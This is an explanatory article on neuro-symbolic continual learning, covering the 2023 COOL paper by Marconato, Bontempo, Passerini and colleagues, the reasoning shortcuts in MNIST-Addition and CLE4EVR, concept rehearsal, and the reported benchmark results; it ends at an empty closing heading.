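# Andrea Passerini and colleagues on neuro-symbolic continual learning and concept rehearsal

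## The problem: learning a series of tasks that share concepts and come with rules

In neuro-symbolic continual learning, a machine-learning model learns a series of tasks, each with its own explicit logical rules, and should master each new task without forgetting the earlier ones. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues posed this problem in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023. They found that supplying the rules in advance reduces forgetting, but that a model can satisfy every rule while misreading its inputs, which they call a "reasoning shortcut". This misreading harms its performance on later tasks. To address this, they proposed COOL, a training method that uses a few hand-annotated examples and trains the model to preserve how it interpreted inputs on earlier tasks.

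### The authors and the earlier work

Emanuele Marconato and Gianpaolo Bontempo are the paper's equal first authors, followed by Elisa Ficarra, Simone Calderara, Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso. Passerini is a professor at the University of Trento, where he heads the Structured Machine Learning group. He and Teso supervised Marconato's doctorate, according to Marconato's web page.

The same six people had published a workshop paper the year before, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2022). A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, meaning human-readable properties of the input such as an object's colour, and then predicts the final label from those concepts in a way it has learned from data. The team introduced two metrics for how much such a model forgets its concepts as new data arrive. They also found that saliency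 maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, stayed more stable when training included annotated attributes.

That work used no rules. It also assumed that new classes share one pool of attributes with the old ones, according to *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of model. The 2023 paper supplied the rules and allowed new concepts to appear during the series of tasks.

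Passerini had already worked on concepts that people can inspect and correct. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2021), which he co-wrote, observes that such a model can go wrong in how it defines its concepts or how it combines them, and proposes that a human supervisor correct both. In an interview, *Beyond the black box* (2025), Passerini gave the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them, which he called being "right for the wrong reason". He said one way to make AI more reliable is to have a predictive system recognise road signs and pedestrians, then apply logical rules to decide how to drive. He was discussing trustworthy AI in general and did not mention the 2023 paper, but it studies this kind of design. He also coordinates TANGO, a European project on joint decisions by people and machines, and in the University of Trento's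 press release on it he called "a deep mutual understanding between humans and machines" essential for effective AI.

### Why networks forget, and the usual remedies

Continual learning means learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. Neural networks are bad at it because training adjusts their parameters to reduce the error on the current data, without protecting the values that earlier tasks depended on. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount that researchers in the 1980s had at first expected the harm to be mild, because they thought many small updates would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because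 people forget far less under similar conditions.

The same network can learn two tasks if their examples arrive mixed together, so forgetting isn't caused by a lack of room in the network. One could avoid it by keeping all the data and retraining on everything whenever new data arrives, and companies often do retrain from scratch, at great cost. Continual learning research usually rules this out by assuming there is too little storage for all the earlier data.

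Three kinds of remedy for forgetting are common. Rehearsal, also known as replay, keeps a small store of old examples and mixes them into the new training, so that the network minimises the sum of its errors on the current and stored data. A small store can be enough because retaining something usually takes less training than learning it. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks, but it is hard to estimate which ones mattered. A variant avoids that estimate by penalising changes in the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Architectural methods freeze the old parameters and add new ones for each task. If every task has its own network, nothing is forgotten, but what is learned on one task cannot help with another, and somebody has to tell the system which task it is facing.

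Large language models also lose earlier skills when developers fine-tune them on one task after another, as *MSSR* (2026) describes. *MSSR* presents replay as especially practical because it works on the data and leaves the model's design unchanged. *SuRe* (2025) reports that replay performs better than the literature often acknowledges, even with randomly selected old examples.

### A neuro-symbolic model at work: MNIST-Addition

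The tasks also come with rules. A neuro-symbolic model has a neural network that predicts concepts and a reasoning step that derives the label from them using rules given in advance. The standard small example is MNIST-Addition. Each input is a pair of images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the only label is their sum, so a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 1 come with the label 5. The concepts are the two digits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each from 0 to 9, and the only rule is $C_1 + C_2 = Y$, where $Y$ is the label.

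Such models are normally trained on labels alone because annotating every concept is expensive, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview that Passerini co-wrote. The network has to work out the digits from the sums, and some sums narrow them down more than others. A sum of 0 is only possible with two zeros, whereas a sum of 11 fits eight ordered pairs, from 2 and 9 to 9 and 2.

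Most of the 2023 experiments use a system named DeepProbLog. Its network gives a probability for each value of each concept, and it treats the concepts as independent once the input is known. The reasoning step then adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to a given label:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} u_K(y \mid c) \prod_{j} p_\theta(c_j \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $c$ a full combination of concept values, $K$ the rules and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The factor $u_K(y \mid c)$ is zero if the rules forbid label $y$ for the combination $c$. If the rules allow several labels for $c$, the factor divides the probability equally among them. In addition tasks, each combination has only one correct sum, so the factor is either 1 or 0.

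Suppose the network rates the first image as a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1, and the second as a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 7 with probability 0.2. Four combinations are possible:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 9 | 7 | 16 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

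The model predicts 5. If the training label is 11, the model has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.18, and training changes the parameters to raise it. The most effective way is to make the network more likely to classify the second image as a 7, so the label for the sum also trains the network to recognize digits.

In this example, each sum arises in only one way. In general, several combinations give the same label, and the formula adds their probabilities. Two digits have 100 combinations, and each further digit multiplies that number by ten, so direct calculation soon becomes impractical. DeepProbLog instead converts the rules into a circuit, a compact structure that merges repeated parts of the calculation. The calculation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The result is exact, and a label that the rules exclude gets a probability of zero.

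A concept bottleneck model can do the same task without being given the rule, but it has to learn addition. The version that Marconato and colleagues built for comparison has a 10-by-10 table of learned weights for each possible sum, because a simple linear layer could not handle the task. New training can overwrite these tables as well as the digit recognition, so the model can forget how to add. In DeepProbLog, new training can damage the digit recognition but does not change the rule for addition.

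### Putting the two together

In the combined problem, the model receives at step $t$ a data set and a set of rules $K^{(t)}$. Both may differ from those of earlier steps. Marconato and colleagues write the process that generates the data of task $t$ as a product of three factors:

$$p^{(t)}(Y \mid C; K^{(t)}) \cdot p(C \mid X) \cdot p^{(t)}(X)$$

From right to left, the terms describe how often each kind of input occurs, which concepts an input shows, and which labels follow from those concepts under the current rules. The first and last carry the index $t$ because they may change from task to task. The middle one, $p(C \mid X)$, has no index because it stays the same. For example, a picture of a dog shows a dog in every task, regardless of the picture's style, how rare dogs have become, or what role dogs play in the rules.

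In medical diagnosis, the paper's own example, the scans, symptoms and conditions may all change between tasks, as may doctors' knowledge of how they relate. Concepts from earlier tasks may also be absent from later ones. If the current task in MNIST-Addition contains only pairs of digits that add up to 16 or 17, no digit below 7 occurs in it, and training on that task alone does nothing to preserve a model's ability to recognise a 2.

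The goal is a low average risk over all tasks so far, where a task's risk is the model's average error on that task's examples under that task's rules:

$$\bar{R}_t(\theta) = \frac{R_t(\theta) + (t-1)\,\bar{R}_{t-1}(\theta)}{t}$$

A bar marks an average over all tasks up to that point. On the right, the first term, $R_t$, is the risk on the current task, and the second covers all the earlier ones. Only the first can be computed exactly, because the second needs data that no longer fit in storage. By the ninth task, the second term has a weight of eight ninths, and a model trained only on current data ignores it. Rehearsal estimates the second term from stored examples. When tasks come with rules, the old rules must be stored too, because an old label makes sense only under the rules of its own task.

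### How safe is the assumption of fixed meanings?

If the middle factor stays the same across tasks, a model that has learned the concepts correctly can take on a new task by swapping in new rules. It will get the labels right as long as the rules are right, which the authors also assume. If the factor changes, there is little point in preserving what the model has learned about concepts.

Marconato and colleagues call the assumption natural, mainly because of how concepts are used in knowledge representation, the field that designs formal vocabularies for computers. Concepts there serve as a shared language between applications, and between machines and people, which works only if the concepts keep their meaning. The researchers also point out that a pedestrian on the road rules out certain routes in any city and any weather, and that in biology, certain signal peptides imply a catalytic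 function regardless of which protein is under study.

This seems right for digits, shapes and colours, but less obviously so for categories that people define and redefine. Two of the 2023 authors, Passerini and Teso, had already written about such categories with Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and others in *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift* (2021). Their example is a digital assistant that infers from location data and nearby devices whom its user, Ann, is with. Dave is Ann's boss until she is promoted and he becomes her subordinate. After that, the sensor readings that used to mean "with the boss" mean something else.

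Whether the 2023 framework can accommodate this depends on what is treated as a concept and what as a rule. If "boss" is a concept that the network reads straight from the sensors, then $p(C \mid X)$ has changed and the assumption fails. If the network only recognises Dave, and a rule states that Dave is the boss, then the promotion changes the rule, which the framework allows. A designer can therefore avoid some apparent counterexamples by putting whatever may be redefined into the rules and keeping the concepts close to what the sensors can pick up, but this requires guessing in advance which definitions will change.

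Other cases are harder to avoid by design. Ann spends most of the semester studying in the library, but after exams she goes there less often and studies less when she does. The meaning of "studying" hasn't changed, but the library's coordinates are now weaker evidence that she is studying. So $p(C \mid X)$ stays constant only if concepts keep their meanings and the input either determines the concept or is equally good evidence for it in every task. A clear photograph of a dog meets the second condition, unlike a set of coordinates. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 may not meet it either, because in a task with only even digits it is almost certainly a 4.

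Bontempelli and colleagues did not think a machine could reliably tell such changes apart from data alone, because a new relation between two concepts affects the data in much the same way as a shift in the concepts themselves. Their system, TRCKD, asks the user what has changed when it detects a difference between recent and older examples. In simulations, a handful of questions was often enough to improve its predictions substantially. The 2023 framework has no such step, and a method built to keep concepts stable would still report Dave as the boss after Ann's promotion.

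## Why right answers do not guarantee right concepts, and how COOL responds

Fixed rules keep a model from forgetting how to add, but they do not ensure that it recognises the digits it is adding. Marconato and colleagues built a small version of MNIST-Addition to show this. Its first task contains only even digits, in four pairings: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. The handwriting varies between images, and the model's only labels are the sums.

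### Four sums, six ways to read them

Suppose the model consistently classifies images of a 4 as some digit $t$. Since 4 + 6 must come out as 10, it has to classify a 6 as $10 - t$. The other pairs then force it to classify a 0 as $t - 4$, an 8 as $12 - t$, and a 2 as $t - 2$. All of these must lie between 0 and 9, so $t$ can be any digit from 4 to 9.

| $t$ | Image of 0 | Image of 2 | Image of 4 | Image of 6 | Image of 8 |
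|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Every row gives the correct sum for every training pair, but only the top row assigns the right concepts to the inputs. The other five are reasoning shortcuts, which assign wrong concepts but still yield the right labels under the rules.

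More images of the same four kinds would not help, because the errors cancel in every training pair. As $t$ rises, the values for 0, 2 and 4 rise and those for 6 and 8 fall, and each pair combines a rising digit with a falling one. Adding the pair 0 + 8 = 8 would not help for the same reason, but adding 4 + 4 = 8 would force $t$ to be 4.

In practice, models often end up with $t = 9$. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between a handwritten 4 and a 9. Once the model reads 4s as 9s, the equations require it to read every even digit as an odd one. The $t = 9$ shortcut is also the only one in the table that keeps all five digits distinct.

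The second task contains only odd digits, in all combinations. Pairs such as 3 + 3 = 6 force the model to classify the odd digits correctly, but no pair in either task mixes odd and even digits. A model can therefore classify both 0s and 5s as 5s and still give the right sum for every training example. The error appears only on new combinations. The model outputs 6 for 0 + 1 because it classifies the 0 as a 5, and 6 for 8 + 8 because it classifies each 8 as a 3.

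Ordinary rehearsal does not prevent this. Replaying a stored 4 and 8 with the label 12 only repeats an equation that the shortcut already satisfies. A model can learn the even digits correctly and still lose them later, if training on odd digits makes it start to read 4s as 9s and its readings of the other even digits change so that every replayed sum is still correct.

Information about the concepts works better. Each column of the table contains six different values, so annotating the images of any one even digit leaves only one row and removes all five shortcuts.

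### Colours that share a code

A rule that only compares two things for equality constrains the concepts much less than addition, which at least ties each digit to a number. In CLE4EVR, another of the 2023 benchmarks, each image shows two rendered objects, and the model has to say whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither.

In an example with colours alone, the first task shows gray and red objects, and the second shows green and blue ones. The model needs two different codes within each task, but in the second task it can give green the code it used for gray, and blue the code it used for red. It then answers every question in both tasks correctly, but if a later image shows a red object next to a blue one, it answers that they have the same colour.

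The full benchmark divides ten colours among five tasks, two per task. Distinguishing all ten would require training to contrast 45 pairs of colours, but it contrasts only five. Each task's two colours can receive different codes out of ten in 90 ways, so the five tasks together allow $90^5$, or about 5.9 billion, assignments of codes to colours, only one of which is intended. Even all 45 contrasts would not determine which code stands for red, so annotating one colour does not settle the others the way annotating one even digit does.

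### Why labels cannot tell the difference

Theorem 1 in the 2023 paper states the general condition. A DeepProbLog model with parameters $\theta$ reaches the highest possible likelihood on a training set $D$ if and only if

$$p_\theta(C \mid x) \models K[Y/y] \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D.$$

Here $K[Y/y]$ stands for the rules with the example's label filled in, such as $C_1 + C_2 = 12$. The symbol $\models$ means that every concept combination with a non-zero probability satisfies those rules.

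The proof relies on the fact that only combinations consistent with the label add to its probability. Once the model puts all its probability on those combinations, the label has probability 1 and the likelihood cannot rise further. For an image of a 4 and an 8, a model certain that the digits are 4 and 8 gives the label 12 a probability of 1, and so does a model certain that they are 9 and 3.

DeepProbLog cannot split its probability between just these two readings, because it treats the digits as independent. If it gave 4 and 9 equal probability for the left image, and 8 and 3 equal probability for the right one, half the total would fall on the wrong sums, 7 and 17. Training therefore pushes it towards certainty about one reading, so its confidence in a digit is poor evidence that the digit is right.

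The theorem holds exactly when each concept combination determines the label, as in all three 2023 benchmarks. When a combination allows several labels, DeepProbLog splits its probability among them, so a combination that allows fewer labels scores higher even if the rules permit both equally. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview gives a version that covers such cases, in which the likelihood is highest when the model's label probabilities match the true ones. Different concept probabilities can still produce the same label probabilities, and then even unlimited data cannot identify the right concept probabilities.

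Other neuro-symbolic designs have the same weakness, because their training also rewards any concepts that fit the label:

- The Semantic Loss is a penalty that developers add to an ordinary network's training. It equals the negative logarithm of the total probability on permitted combinations, so it is zero for the correct digits and for a shortcut alike.
- Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Their score also reaches its maximum for any combination that satisfies the rules with certainty.
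- Abductive learning finds the permitted combination closest to the network's current prediction and trains the network on it. If the network already takes a 4 and an 8 for a 9 and a 3, the closest combination that adds up to 12 is 9 and 3, and training reinforces the error.

According to the overview, these designs share every shortcut in which the network assigns all probability to one combination of concept values, but they can differ on shortcuts that spread probability over several combinations.

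### Counting shortcuts

A few months after the COOL paper, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how many such shortcuts a task has. Let $m$ be a mapping from the true concepts $g$ to the concepts that the model predicts, and let $r_K$ give the label that follows from a set of concepts under the rules. Leaving out the intended mapping, the number of shortcuts is

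$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ r_K(m(g)) = r_K(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G) \Big\} - 1.$$

The sum runs over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all mappings the network can represent. It counts those that give the right label for every concept combination in the training data, $\mathrm{supp}(G)$. The formula assumes that an input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It also shows four causes of shortcuts.

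Some rules allow a model to give right answers with wrong concepts. Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should, so even training data that cover every possible situation cannot rule out this mistake. If someone reused the model's concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on with pedestrians in the road.

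The four even sums in the data allow five shortcuts, but adding one more kind of pair, such as 4 + 4, would remove them all.

All the mappings in the count are equally good under a training objective that uses only labels. Adding a term to the objective, such as one for annotated concepts, can exclude some of them.

A network that processes both digit images together can get the sum right without identifying either digit. If all training sums are 2 or 3, it can always label the first digit 2 and the second 0 or 1 to match. Even with all 100 digit pairs in the training data, more than $10^{78}$ mappings give the right sums. If the same network classifies each image separately, with the same data, only the correct mapping does, because pairs of equal digits such as 7 + 7 = 14 determine every digit. The 2023 experiments classify the images separately, and shortcuts still arise.

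Takemura, Inoue and Nishino's *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for all assignments of values that meet a list of conditions. On MNIST-EvenOdd, which combines the four even sums with four similar odd ones, their program found 35 shortcuts. This agrees with the table above, since six solutions for each half make 36 combinations, one of which is correct. The 2023 analysis gave seven solutions per half, but the equations have only six. Only one of the 35 shortcuts keeps all ten digits distinct, by reading every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even.

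Takemura and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no polynomial-time method can answer the question for every task unless P = NP. They also showed that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and that choosing the smallest set of annotations from a given list that removes them all is NP-hard.

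These results concern the worst case, and common benchmarks can be much easier. The program took about half a second even on driving tasks with 21 concepts, although it stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. For MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating two digits was enough to remove all 35 shortcuts. Annotating one would not have been enough, because a label with ten possible values cannot distinguish 36 candidates (the 35 shortcuts and the correct solution).

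Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, criticises part of their analysis. The analysis defines symmetries as ways of relabelling concept values that turn one valid assignment into another, with the same relabelling applied to every concept. Xu points out that this definition does not fit CLE4EVR, where colours and shapes have different sets of values. When Xu padded those sets to a common size, the definition left 91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained. A corrected version, with a separate relabelling for each concept, explained all of them. The digit counts above do not depend on the disputed definition.

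A list of possible shortcuts also doesn't show which ones models will learn in training. Xu trained models on digit arithmetic and observed 94 shortcuts, all where the target was a product equal to zero. Zero times anything is zero, so the other digit hardly matters. No shortcuts occurred at twelve other targets where the theory also allowed them for this architecture.

### How COOL works

COOL, short for COncept-level cOntinual Learning, is meant to get the concepts right early and then keep them stable. It starts with concept supervision, in which a small share of the training examples are annotated with concepts as well as labels. Training penalises the model for giving the annotated concepts a low probability. Marconato and colleagues consider this step essential wherever shortcuts are possible and optional elsewhere.

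The method also keeps a store of past examples, chosen so that every example seen so far has the same chance of being in it. Along with each input $x$ and its label $y$, it saves $\tilde{q}_c$, the probabilities the model gave to the concepts before the new task began. Saving these probabilities takes little extra space, since the images account for 6.27 of the 6.36 megabytes in a store of 1,000 digit pairs.

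When a new task $t$ arrives, the model minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}^{(t)} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COOL}}$$

They cover the labels of the new task, the annotated concepts, with a weight $w$, and the stored examples. For a batch $M$ drawn from the store, the last one is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COOL}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(x, \tilde{q}_c, y) \in M} \Big[ \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C \mid x) \,\|\, \tilde{q}_c\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y \mid x; K) \Big].$$

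The term weighted by $\beta$ is ordinary label rehearsal, where $K$ stands for the rules of the task the example came from. The term weighted by $\alpha$ is concept rehearsal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose that, after the first task, the model gave an image of a 4 a probability of 0.97 of being a 4 and 0.01 of being a 9. During the second task, these probabilities drift to 0.1 for a 4 and 0.9 for a 9. If the predictions for the other even digits shift to match, the replayed sums are right again and label rehearsal does not correct the drift. But the KL term for this image rises from zero to about 3.8, so training pushes the prediction back towards 4. Storing the model's old label predictions instead of its concepts would not push it back, because the shortcut preserves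 those predictions too.

COOL also allows rules to change and new concepts to appear in later tasks. The developer adds outputs to the network for the new concepts, and concept rehearsal protects the old ones.

### What Theorem 2 guarantees

The case for concept rehearsal rests on a bound on forgetting. Write $\theta'$ for the model's parameters before the new task and $\theta$ for those after it. Theorem 2 states that if both models give every correct label a non-zero probability, then

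$$\bar{R}_t(\theta) \le \frac{1}{t} R_t(\theta) + \frac{t-1}{t} \Big[ \bar{R}_{t-1}(\theta') + \gamma \sum_{s<t} \sum_{(x,y) \in D^{(s)}} \big\| p_\theta(C \mid x) - p_{\theta'}(C \mid x) \big\|_1 \Big].$$

The left side is the average risk over all tasks so far. The right side contains the risk on the new task, the old model's risk on the earlier tasks, and the total change in concept probabilities on the earlier data, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$. So a model that does well on the new task and keeps the concepts of a good predecessor will also do well on the old tasks, whatever their rules are.

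The proof uses the fact that a label's probability is a weighted sum of concept probabilities, with no weight above 1, so it cannot change by more than they do in total. The risk depends on the logarithm of the label's probability, and the logarithm is steep near zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the loss by about 0.12, while an equal fall from 0.11 to 0.01 raises it by about 2.4. The constant $\gamma$ must cover the steepest case, so it is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest probability that either model gives to a correct label.

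One badly forgotten example can make $\varepsilon$ tiny and the theorem's bound too loose to be useful. Marconato and colleagues reply that training raises the lowest likelihood. The theorem also states that $\gamma$ depends only on the architecture, the rules and the data, but in the proof it also depends on how well the two models fit the data, so it can change during training.

The bound sums over all earlier data, but COOL can limit the change in concept probabilities only on the examples it has stored. For those, Pinsker's inequality ensures that a small KL divergence means a small change. For the rest, COOL relies on the network treating similar images alike, which is not guaranteed.

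Finally, the bound concerns the labels of past tasks, and stable concepts help with future tasks only if they were right to begin with. If the model already mistakes every 4 for a 9 when the first task ends, concept rehearsal will preserve the error. The model can then satisfy the bound and get every sum right on both tasks, but still answer 6 to 0 + 1.

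## What the experiments on three benchmarks found

Marconato and colleagues built three benchmarks to test two claims. MNAdd-Seq has no reasoning shortcuts, so it shows how much the rules themselves reduce forgetting. MNAdd-Shortcut and CLE4EVR allow many shortcuts, and they test whether COOL learns the right concepts and keeps them.

### Measures and competing methods

Label accuracy is the share of correct final answers over all tasks, measured after training on the last one, so forgetting lowers it. Concept accuracy is the same measure for the concepts, such as single digits. Forward transfer measures how much learning earlier tasks helps a model on later ones. Out-of-distribution accuracy, the measure most likely to expose a shortcut, covers combinations of known concepts that never occurred together in training, such as an even digit next to an odd one.

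The competing methods come from ordinary continual learning, which makes no use of rules:

- Fine-tuning trains on each new task with no protection against forgetting.
- Experience Replay (ER) is plain rehearsal of stored examples with their labels.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the network's earlier raw outputs for those examples and penalises the network for departing from them.
- DER++ adds the correct labels of the stored examples to DER.
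- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) is a form of regularisation and stores no examples.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) records how the old network responds to the new task's inputs and trains it to keep responding that way.

LwF has a problem when the new task contains only high digits, because the old network's responses to those digits provide little information about how it reads a 0.

DER++ is the closest relative of COOL. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced it, and Calderara is an author of both papers. Its loss is

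$$\mathcal{L}_{t} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\| z' - h_\theta(x') \|_2^2\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y'', f_\theta(x''))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on the current task, $z'$ the stored output for an old input $x'$, and $h_\theta(x')$ the current output for it. The last term is ordinary rehearsal of an old input $x''$ with its label $y''$. COOL has the same structure but compares concept probabilities where DER++ compares outputs for the final answer. A gap between the two on the shortcut benchmarks is therefore fairly direct evidence about concept rehearsal.

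DER++ is also a strong baseline. Buzzega and colleagues found that it beat an online version of EWC by a wide margin, and suggested that estimates of a parameter's importance from an early task may become unreliable later. More recently, it was the strongest single method in the task-incremental comparison of *Neural Succession* (2026), where the model knows which task each input belongs to. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) uses it to measure how far regularisation lags behind replay, and reports that methods like EWC fail when a model has to tell apart classes from all tasks at once, even if it starts with good visual features.

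EWC may work better than the 2023 comparison showed. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) presents a corrected version that raises accuracy from about 33% to 64% in one test on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. This matters less for COOL because its main competitors are the replay methods.

### What the rules contribute

MNAdd-Seq divides MNIST-Addition into nine tasks with two sums each, from 0 and 1 in the first task to 16 and 17 in the last. Each sum appears in only one task, but the same digit can appear in several. The first task contains only 0s and 1s, the fifth contains all ten digits, and the ninth contains only 7s, 8s and 9s. No 0 appears after the fifth task, so a model has to retain its ability to classify 0s through four rounds of training on other digits.

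There are no shortcuts because the sums in each task determine all of its digits. In the ninth task, 8 + 8 = 16 forces the model to read an 8 correctly. Then 8 + 9 = 17 determines the 9, and 7 + 9 = 16 determines the 7. In every other task too, the even sum includes a pair of equal digits, and the remaining digits follow from it one by one.

On this benchmark Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which has the rule for addition, with a concept bottleneck model, which has to learn it. They annotated the digits in 10% of the examples for the bottleneck model and in none for DeepProbLog. The label accuracies, in per cent, were:

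| Training method | Concept bottleneck model, 10% annotated | DeepProbLog, no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 18.6 | 68.3 |
| COOL | 38.0 | 71.9 |

If all tasks count equally, a model that remembered the last task perfectly and nothing else would score about 11%. The bottleneck model with DER does not score much higher. Supplying the rule adds almost 50 percentage points under DER and 34 under COOL, even though the annotation gives the model without the rule an advantage.

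The benchmark's design partly explains the size of the gap. Each task introduces two new sums, so the bottleneck model risks forgetting how to compute the earlier ones every time. The result is still good evidence that a correct and complete rule protects a model from forgetting, but the benefit would presumably be smaller if the rule were incomplete or if the step from concepts to labels were easier to learn.

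COOL doubles the bottleneck model's accuracy compared with DER. The likely reason is that concept rehearsal protects its digits.

Within DeepProbLog, COOL's lead in label accuracy is only 3.6 points, which is within the spread between runs, so it is not good evidence of an improvement. Label accuracy is also a fairly strict measure here, because a model normally gets a sum right only if it reads both digits correctly. If errors on the two digits are independent, a model that reads 84% of digits correctly gets only about 70% of the sums right.

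COOL's clear gain is in forward transfer, where it scores 83.2 and DER scores 44.5. DeepProbLog's rule already covers sums that have not yet appeared in training, so the model can handle them as soon as it recognises the digits. COOL preserves the digit predictions directly, while DER preserves them only indirectly, through the predicted sums. The two methods end up with similar label accuracy, but the difference in transfer suggests that COOL's digit predictions were more usable during training.

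### What happens when shortcuts are possible

MNAdd-Shortcut has two tasks, the first with even digits and the second with odd digits. CLE4EVR has five tasks that involve comparing rendered objects, and Marconato and colleagues tested it with 0%, 1% and 10% of the examples annotated. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) uses a later version of CLE4EVR.

Without annotation, COOL does not help, because concept rehearsal then preserves whatever shortcut the model learned on the first task.

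A few annotations change this. The table compares COOL with DER++ in per cent. The CLE4EVR figures are for 1% annotation.

| Benchmark | Measure | COOL | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLE4EVR | Label accuracy | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| CLE4EVR | Concept accuracy | 85.9 | 20.9 |
| CLE4EVR | Out-of-distribution accuracy | 91.1 | 32.4 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | Label accuracy | 67.9 | 76.8 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | Out-of-distribution accuracy | 53.2 | 5.9 |

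#### CLE4EVR

On CLE4EVR, the two methods predict the labels about equally well, but DER++ identifies only about a fifth of the concepts. Each task contains two of the ten colours, so a model that recognised only the colours of the most recent task would get 20% of them right, close to DER++'s result.

Replaying images does little to improve the model, since the answer that two colours differ stays correct however their codes change, as long as the two codes are different.

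DER++ scores 32.4% on the out-of-distribution images, which looks much more like the result of reusing the same codes in every task than of assigning them at random. Two colours from different tasks would share a code about one time in ten if codes were assigned at random, but half the time if every task used the same two codes. That reuse would limit accuracy to about 50% through colour alone, and shared codes for shapes would lower it further.

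COOL's 91.1% needs more careful interpretation because the correct answer for every image in this test set is "different", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. COOL's 83.2% on the ordinary test shows that it does not always answer "different", but this set is still easy for it. If COOL mistakes red for gray next to a blue object, it still correctly answers "different", whereas the same mistake about one of two red objects would make its answer wrong. This probably explains why COOL does better on new combinations than on familiar ones. The concept accuracies, 85.9% against 20.9%, are more reliable evidence.

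The model also gets help finding the objects. Marconato and colleagues trained an object detector on the first task and then froze it, so later training could not damage it. CLE4EVR therefore tests whether a model forgets what colours and shapes look like, but not whether it forgets how to locate objects in an image. All the methods share this advantage, so it doesn't explain COOL's lead. But a system that had to keep training its detector could forget more than the models did here.

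#### MNAdd-Shortcut

On MNAdd-Shortcut, the competing methods end with a concept accuracy near 50%. The second task provides enough information to identify the odd digits correctly, but with any shortcut on the first task, a model misidentifies all five even digits, so it gets five of the ten digits right.

The same reasoning predicts accuracy on new combinations. Training covers all pairs of odd digits and the four even pairings, which leaves 67 pairs, counting both orders. A model that has taken a shortcut gets every mixed pair wrong, because it misreads the even digit and reads the odd one correctly. Among the new even pairs, its errors cancel only in 0 + 8 and 2 + 6, in either order. It would therefore get four of the 67 pairs right, or 6.0%, if the test contains every new pair equally often. DER++ scored 5.9%. The agreement may be partly luck, but one would expect it from a model that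 has settled on a shortcut and would have no particular reason to expect it from random confusion about digits.

This helps explain COOL's lower label accuracy, 67.9% against 76.8%. A model that uses the most common shortcut needs only five categories for the ten digits and never has to distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9. A model with the right concepts has to tell them apart, and to keep doing so while it trains on a task with many 9s and no 4s. The extra errors this causes lower COOL's label accuracy, but the new combinations require the distinction.

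The ranking of the methods therefore depends on what the model will be used for. DER++ is better by almost nine points on familiar pairs but nearly useless on new ones. COOL is also far from reliable on new pairs. Its accuracy of 53.2% corresponds to reading about 73% of digits correctly, again assuming independent errors. Its advantage there is very large mainly because DER++ fails almost completely.

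### The cost, and how far to trust the numbers

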